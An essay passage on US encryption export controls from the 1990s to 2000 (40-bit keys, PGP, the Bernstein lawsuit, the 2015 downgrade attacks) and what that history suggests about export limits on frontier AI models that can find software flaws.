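Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the late 1990s, American companies generally needed a licence to export strong encryption, and they often sold foreign customers a weaker version with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

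The rule was meant to help American intelligence agencies read foreign messages. It left foreign users with weaker security and cost American companies sales. It later weakened Americans' security too. In 2015, about 15 years after the rule ended, researchers found that attackers could still force some browsers and websites to use the old, weak keys.

Meanwhile, strong encryption spread. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon reached other countries. A 1999 study at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit and pressure from industry gave the government further reasons to loosen its export rules. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review. People could publish source code online if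 they notified the government.

Castro argues from the encryption debate that limits on mainstream American providers would do little to stop determined criminals, who could get similar models elsewhere. He is right where foreign developers have already published equally capable models. The encryption history is less relevant to a model well ahead of those, because an export rule that delays attackers by four months may give defenders enough time to repair their systems.

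Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread made most of them safer, even though it helped some criminals. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. Officials who relaxed the encryption rules accepted that they would read fewer messages, whereas those who allow the release of a capable hacking model accept a risk to hospitals that may not have fixed the flaws in their software.

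A small team could write an encryption program, so no government could have prevented new ones. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open weights. If China adopts its draft export catalogue and refuses licences, the foreign supply of these models could shrink, and an American limit on new models would then be harder to evade than the encryption rules were.
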